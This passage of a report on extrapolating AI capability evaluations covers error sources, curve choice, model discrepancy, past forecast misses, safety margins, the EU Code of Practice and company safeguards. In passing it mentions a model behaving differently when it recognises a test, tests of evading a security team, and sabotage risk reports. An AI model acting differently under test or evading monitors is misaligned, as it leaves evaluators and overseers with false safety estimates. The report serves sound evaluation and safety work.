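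| Method | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The three methods were almost equally good on familiar tasks, but word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, the word embeddings' score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.79 on new tasks and 0.40 on new benchmarks. An evaluator who had checked word embeddings only on new tasks would probably have trusted them.

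Two observables that rank today's models equally well may disagree about much stronger ones. A similar problem occurs with physical measurements. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two models to infer air temperature from different but overlapping sets of sensors. The two had similar average errors on later data, but the disagreement between them varied with the temperature.

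Success on nearby tasks can therefore rule out a bad observable, but it can't by itself justify an inference about distant tasks. Evaluators also need a reason to think that the same skills decide success on both. The rated demands provide one, and they held up best. But their score for o1, the strongest model in the study, still fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to having too few very hard questions and to combinations of demands that their data didn't cover.

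A dangerous task may also require a skill that no safe test requires. In Prunty and colleagues' measurement layout, a skill that a task doesn't require drops out of the formula for that task. If no test has anyone watching for intruders, the results can't change the evaluators' initial assumption about how well a model avoids detection. Evaluators could learn about this skill from even a few tests with a simulated defender, but not from thousands more without one.

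## How to estimate the extrapolation error

Even with a well-chosen observable, an estimate for the target regime can be wrong, and evaluators need some idea of how wrong. The error has four possible sources:

1. Evaluators have too few runs or tasks, so chance affects the result, as with ten attempts at a cyber range.
2. They fit the wrong curve. It matches the results they have but departs from the truth beyond them.
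3. Their observables miss part of the target skill. No cyber test discussed so far measures how well a model avoids a security team, for example.
4. Conditions or behaviour change between the test and the target. Attackers may send kinds of query that the test lacked, or a model may act differently because it recognises the test.

### What each check can detect

Evaluators have five main ways to look for these errors. They can use a *bootstrap*, as METR does for its margins of error, resampling the tasks at random many times and refitting the curve each time. They can use *cross-validation*, fitting the curve to some of the results and predicting the rest. In a *backtest*, they predict the newest results from the older ones. They can also fit other curves to the same data or wait for the real outcome.

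| Check | Too few runs or tasks | Wrong curve | Missing skill | Changed conditions or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cross-validation | Partly | Within the range of the tasks | Only if some tasks need the skill | No |
| Backtest | Partly | As far as the newer data reach | Only if the newer tests need the skill | Only changes that have already happened |
| Alternative curves | No | Shows how much the choice matters, but not which curve is right | No | No |
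| Later outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A bootstrap only resamples tasks that evaluators already have, so no resample will contain a defended network. Its margin of error is too narrow whenever one of the other three sources of error matters. AISI checked its cyber trend by refitting it without one model at a time. That check also reused only existing data, and it did not indicate that the next two models would be far above the trend.

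Later outcomes are the best check because they reflect all four sources of error at once, but this also makes it hard to tell the sources apart. The Cybench forecast was 16 points too low, and that number alone doesn't show how much of the error came from the curve, weak elicitation in the older results, or a change in how developers trained their models. If the target capability is dangerous, the outcome may also be a disaster the estimate was supposed to help prevent.

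### Two curves that fit the same results

Suppose a model passes half of all 2-hour tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks. A logistic curve, the S-shape in most measurement models, fits both results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + t/2)

Here t is the task length in hours. A Cauchy curve, one of the alternatives that METR tried on its own data, fits them too:

P(success) = 1/2 − (1/π) × arctan(0.993 × ln(t/2))

The Cauchy curve has thicker tails, meaning that it approaches 100% and 0% more slowly.

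| Task length | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.2% | 93.4% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 69% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 20% |
| 32 hours | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| 128 hours | 1.5% | 7.6% |

Between 30 minutes and 8 hours, the logistic and Cauchy curves differ by less than three percentage points, so cross-validation on tasks in that range would hardly separate them. If the logistic curve is the true one, its average squared error on 4-hour tasks is 0.2222, and the Cauchy curve's is 0.2229. Evaluators would need about 2,700 independent runs on 4-hour tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 128 hours, roughly 60 runs would usually be enough, but a task of that length takes a person more than three working weeks.

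The choice of curve matters a lot if an agent can keep trying. With 20 independent attempts at a 128-hour task, its chance of succeeding at least once is 27% on the logistic curve and 79% on the Cauchy curve.

Results on very short tasks can distinguish the curves. The Cauchy curve predicts that the model fails 6.6% of one-minute tasks, and the logistic curve predicts 0.8%. Leading models sometimes fail trivial tasks, which favours a thick tail at that end. But these failures are evidence about 128-hour tasks only if the true curve is symmetric, which results on short tasks can't show. If it is symmetric, a model that often fails easy tasks also often succeeds unexpectedly on hard ones.

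Fitting alternative curves lets evaluators report a range, here 1.5% to 7.6%, instead of a single figure, but the range covers only the curves they tried. A curve that drops sharply at 20 hours, perhaps because an agent loses track of its own work, would fit the observed results just as well.

### When more data make a wrong answer more confident

Statisticians who work with computer simulations have studied this problem for decades. A simulation of a physical system has unknown parameters, which researchers calibrate against observations. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a framework that gives the simulation's own error a separate term:

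observation = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here η is the simulation's output for conditions x and parameters θ, and δ(x) is the *model discrepancy*, the difference that remains between reality and the simulation when the parameters are right. If researchers leave out δ, the fitting procedure adjusts the parameters to make up for faults in the model's structure. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, a 2025 review, notes that this often biases the parameters.

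*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) illustrates the effect with a simple machine that turns effort into work. In theory, the work is 0.65 times the effort x. Friction reduces it to 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x), so the true relationship is slightly curved. An analyst who doesn't know about friction fits a straight line through the origin to observations with efforts between 0.1 and 4. The first two columns below are O'Hagan's, and the third extends his fitted lines to an effort of 20, where the machine actually produces 6.5 units of work.

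| Observations | Fitted slope (standard error) | Predicted work at effort 20, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 (0.029) | 11.2 (10.1 to 12.4) |
| 31 | 0.570 (0.017) | 11.4 (10.7 to 12.1) |
| 91 | 0.571 (0.012) | 11.4 (10.9 to 11.9) |
| Unlimited | 0.565 (0) | 11.3 exactly |

More data narrows the interval around a prediction that is 74% too high. A bootstrap interval would narrow in the same way, because the bootstrap resamples the same observations.

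O'Hagan's second example is closer to predicting a model that doesn't exist yet. An object heats up and then cools, and the analyst tries to predict its peak temperature with a formula that is slightly wrong. From 91 observations of the early heating, the analyst predicts a peak of 19.4, with a standard error of 1.6, but the true peak is 12.2. When the observations run past the peak, the estimate improves to 11.9, but its standard error of 0.08 is still far too small to account for the remaining error.

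Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) argue that these results are typical of fitting an imperfect model. They represent δ with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over smooth curves, and estimate its shape from the data. Predictions within the range of the data are then correct. Beyond that range, the data contain no information about δ, so the prediction reverts to that of the fitted simulation. The prediction interval is wider there, but O'Hagan warns that it may still be too narrow.

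More observations can't fix this because, for any slope θ of the line, some discrepancy δ makes the total match reality perfectly. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* describes a constraint that makes θ and δ easier to tell apart, but the constraint can't replace observations from outside the tested range.

Prior knowledge of how the model is wrong helps. In the machine example, an engineer would know that the loss to friction is zero at zero effort and grows as effort rises. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true slope only when they built in realistic knowledge of this kind. AI evaluators also know that a security team can only make an intrusion harder, and that better tools and unforeseen shortcuts can only make it easier. This gives the direction of each discrepancy but not its size, and the directions conflict.

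### How large the known errors were

Past misses are the most direct evidence of size.

| Estimate | How its makers judged the error | Outcome known? | Direction of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's six-month limit for OpenAI's models | Bootstrap, with the final limit rounded up to 20 hours | Partly, for three released models | No miss found |
| AISI's growth rate for cyber skills | Refitting without one model at a time | Yes, for the next two models | Too low |
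| Benchmark forecasts for agents | Backtest and 95% intervals | Yes | Too low on Cybench and RE-Bench, and one too high and one too low on SWE-bench Verified |
| Milestone estimates of agents' success | 97.5% intervals | For ten harmless tasks, but not for self-proliferation | Too low on all ten when only the final answer counted |
| Rare harmful outputs | Errors on held-out queries | For up to 90,000 queries, but not billions | Mostly too high on generated queries, and too low on users' toxic prompts |
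| Novices' laboratory success with AI | Comparison of forecasts with a randomised trial | For harmless tasks only | Too high |
| Chance that a criminal group's malware works | Disagreement among experts | No | Unknown |

Each outcome in the table comes from a harder or later test that was still safe to run, not from the high-stakes conditions. The table therefore shows how large the errors were for fairly short extrapolations.

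Forecasts of what AI systems can do alone were usually too low, while the clearest overestimate was about people using AI. The sample is small, though, and researchers may be more likely to write about forecasts that failed.

The errors are easier to compare after converting percentages to log-odds, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). A difference of 1 on this scale multiplies or divides the odds of success by 2.7. The high-elicitation forecast for Cybench was too low by 0.9, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high by 0.5. Experts overestimated novices' success in the laboratory by 1.9. The milestone estimate for editing a script, where success was rare, was too low by 3.4. Errors of 1 or 2 are therefore common even when both the estimate and the outcome come from safe tests.

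### Forecasts registered in advance

People who already know an outcome can adjust a method until it would have predicted that outcome. OpenAI avoided this by recording its predictions for GPT-4's programming scores before training ended. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes making such predictions a regular test of developers, which he calls a *prediction evaluation*. One version works like this:

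1. A developer submits a model to a regulator, together with its test results.
2. The regulator builds a second set of tests with more varied inputs, and describes them to the developer in detail.
3. The developer predicts whether the model will pass each one, under supervision so that it cannot run them first.
4. The regulator compares the predictions with the results.

A developer whose predictions are little better than chance probably doesn't understand how its results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then demand more tests or closer monitoring, or block the release. Chan suggests comparing the developer with outsiders who know only basic facts such as the model's size and training compute. Without such a comparison, a good score might just mean that the tests were easy to predict.

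He also raises objections. A developer could skip the predictions and run more tests, and if the model passed those too, the surprises might not matter. Or perhaps nobody can predict such results well, and then the scores wouldn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Prediction evaluations are most useful when more tests can't be run, but then the predictions can't be scored either. Good scores on safe tests would show only that the developer can extrapolate from some safe tests to others.

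Chan notes that underestimating a capability may cost more than overestimating it, since the developer might release a dangerous model. Penalising underestimates more heavily would tempt developers to exaggerate, and he suggests that regulators also judge their reasoning. Statisticians have another solution, the *quantile score*. The developer states a limit that it expects the outcome to stay below 97.5% of the time, and receives a penalty of

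- 0.975 × (outcome − limit) if the outcome is above the limit
- 0.025 × (limit − outcome) if it is below

A result one hour above the stated limit gets 39 times the penalty of a result one hour below it. With this weighting, the developer minimizes its expected penalty by stating the limit it believes the result has a 97.5% chance of staying under. METR's worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes and GPT-5.2 reached 6.6 hours, so the penalty would be 0.17. If the model had reached 20 hours, the penalty would have been 6.4.

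A few forecasts can't show whether their stated limits hold as often as they should. A limit that fails one time in five would still hold in three out of three tests about half the time. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence takes 14 independent successes in a row, and even a limit that does hold 97.5% of the time has a 30% chance of failing at least once in 14 tests. Forecast errors for models from the same developer also share many causes, so these forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

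### From an error estimate to a safety margin

A safety margin is the distance that a developer keeps between its estimate and the level of danger it considers unacceptable. To calculate one, the developer can add a discrepancy to the usual S-curve:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b) + δ

In the earlier example, with ability 3, difficulty 7 and steepness 1, the log-odds without δ are −4 and the chance of success is 1.8%. Suppose the evaluators give δ a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, which is in line with the known misses. The 95% range for the chance of success runs from 0.1% to 26%. The average is 4.4%, more than double the original estimate, because a positive δ raises the probability more than an equally large negative δ lowers it.

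If the developer wants to be 97.5% sure that the chance is below 10%, the central estimate has to be below about 0.6%. The gap between 0.6% and 10% is the safety margin. Past errors may also lean in one direction. If the evaluators expect their log-odds estimates to be too low by 1 on average, the central estimate has to be below 0.2%.

Running the same safe tasks more times barely reduces this margin. If the extrapolation error has a standard deviation of 1.5, and having too few runs adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total is √(1.5² + 0.5²), or 1.58. Unlimited runs would only reduce it to 1.5.

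The theoretical model by Bova and colleagues gives a margin for a different error, that of tests missing some of the danger. If test sensitivity is a constant r, the highest level the tests detect is on average about 1/r below the true level. To cover the shortfall 95% of the time, a developer would have to add 3/r to its result. The margin should therefore be smaller when tests are more sensitive, but its size can't be calculated because r is unknown.

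#### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is, according to the European Commission, a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It includes a chapter on the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign the Code define risk levels, mainly by measurable capabilities, and include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable.

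The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation, safeguards that fail, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The last item in effect calls for a record of past misses like the table above. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but sets no minimum. The company must explain its margin in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

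Other provisions address specific sources of error. Evaluators must elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the company's risk scenarios could. If a company can't find qualified outside evaluators, it must treat their absence as additional uncertainty. Each company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached, and may express this as a probability distribution. Scoring those forecasts afterwards would build the record of accuracy that the margin is supposed to reflect.

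One provision of the Code depends heavily on extrapolation. It lets a company skip outside evaluations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and the company can show this partly through scores on quick benchmarks. The Code requires a sufficiently wide margin here as well, and the company must know of no other reason to expect more risk. But two models with equal general scores can differ a lot in one dangerous skill, so a wider margin on the general score is a poor substitute for testing that skill.

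#### What companies do

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* expressed a safety margin in words, letting the company deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not rely solely on its capability assessments.

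OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows a margin in practice, because the company began taking precautions before it concluded that the model had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company first announced that the model might reach this level, then ran more evaluations. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) concluded that it did. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs.

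By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from sandboxed research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company trains its frontier models without live internet access and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Separate stages let evaluators check each prediction against results from the next stage before making another, so they don't have to extrapolate directly from the sandbox to public release. Sandbox results still can't fully predict how a model will behave when it first uses live tools.
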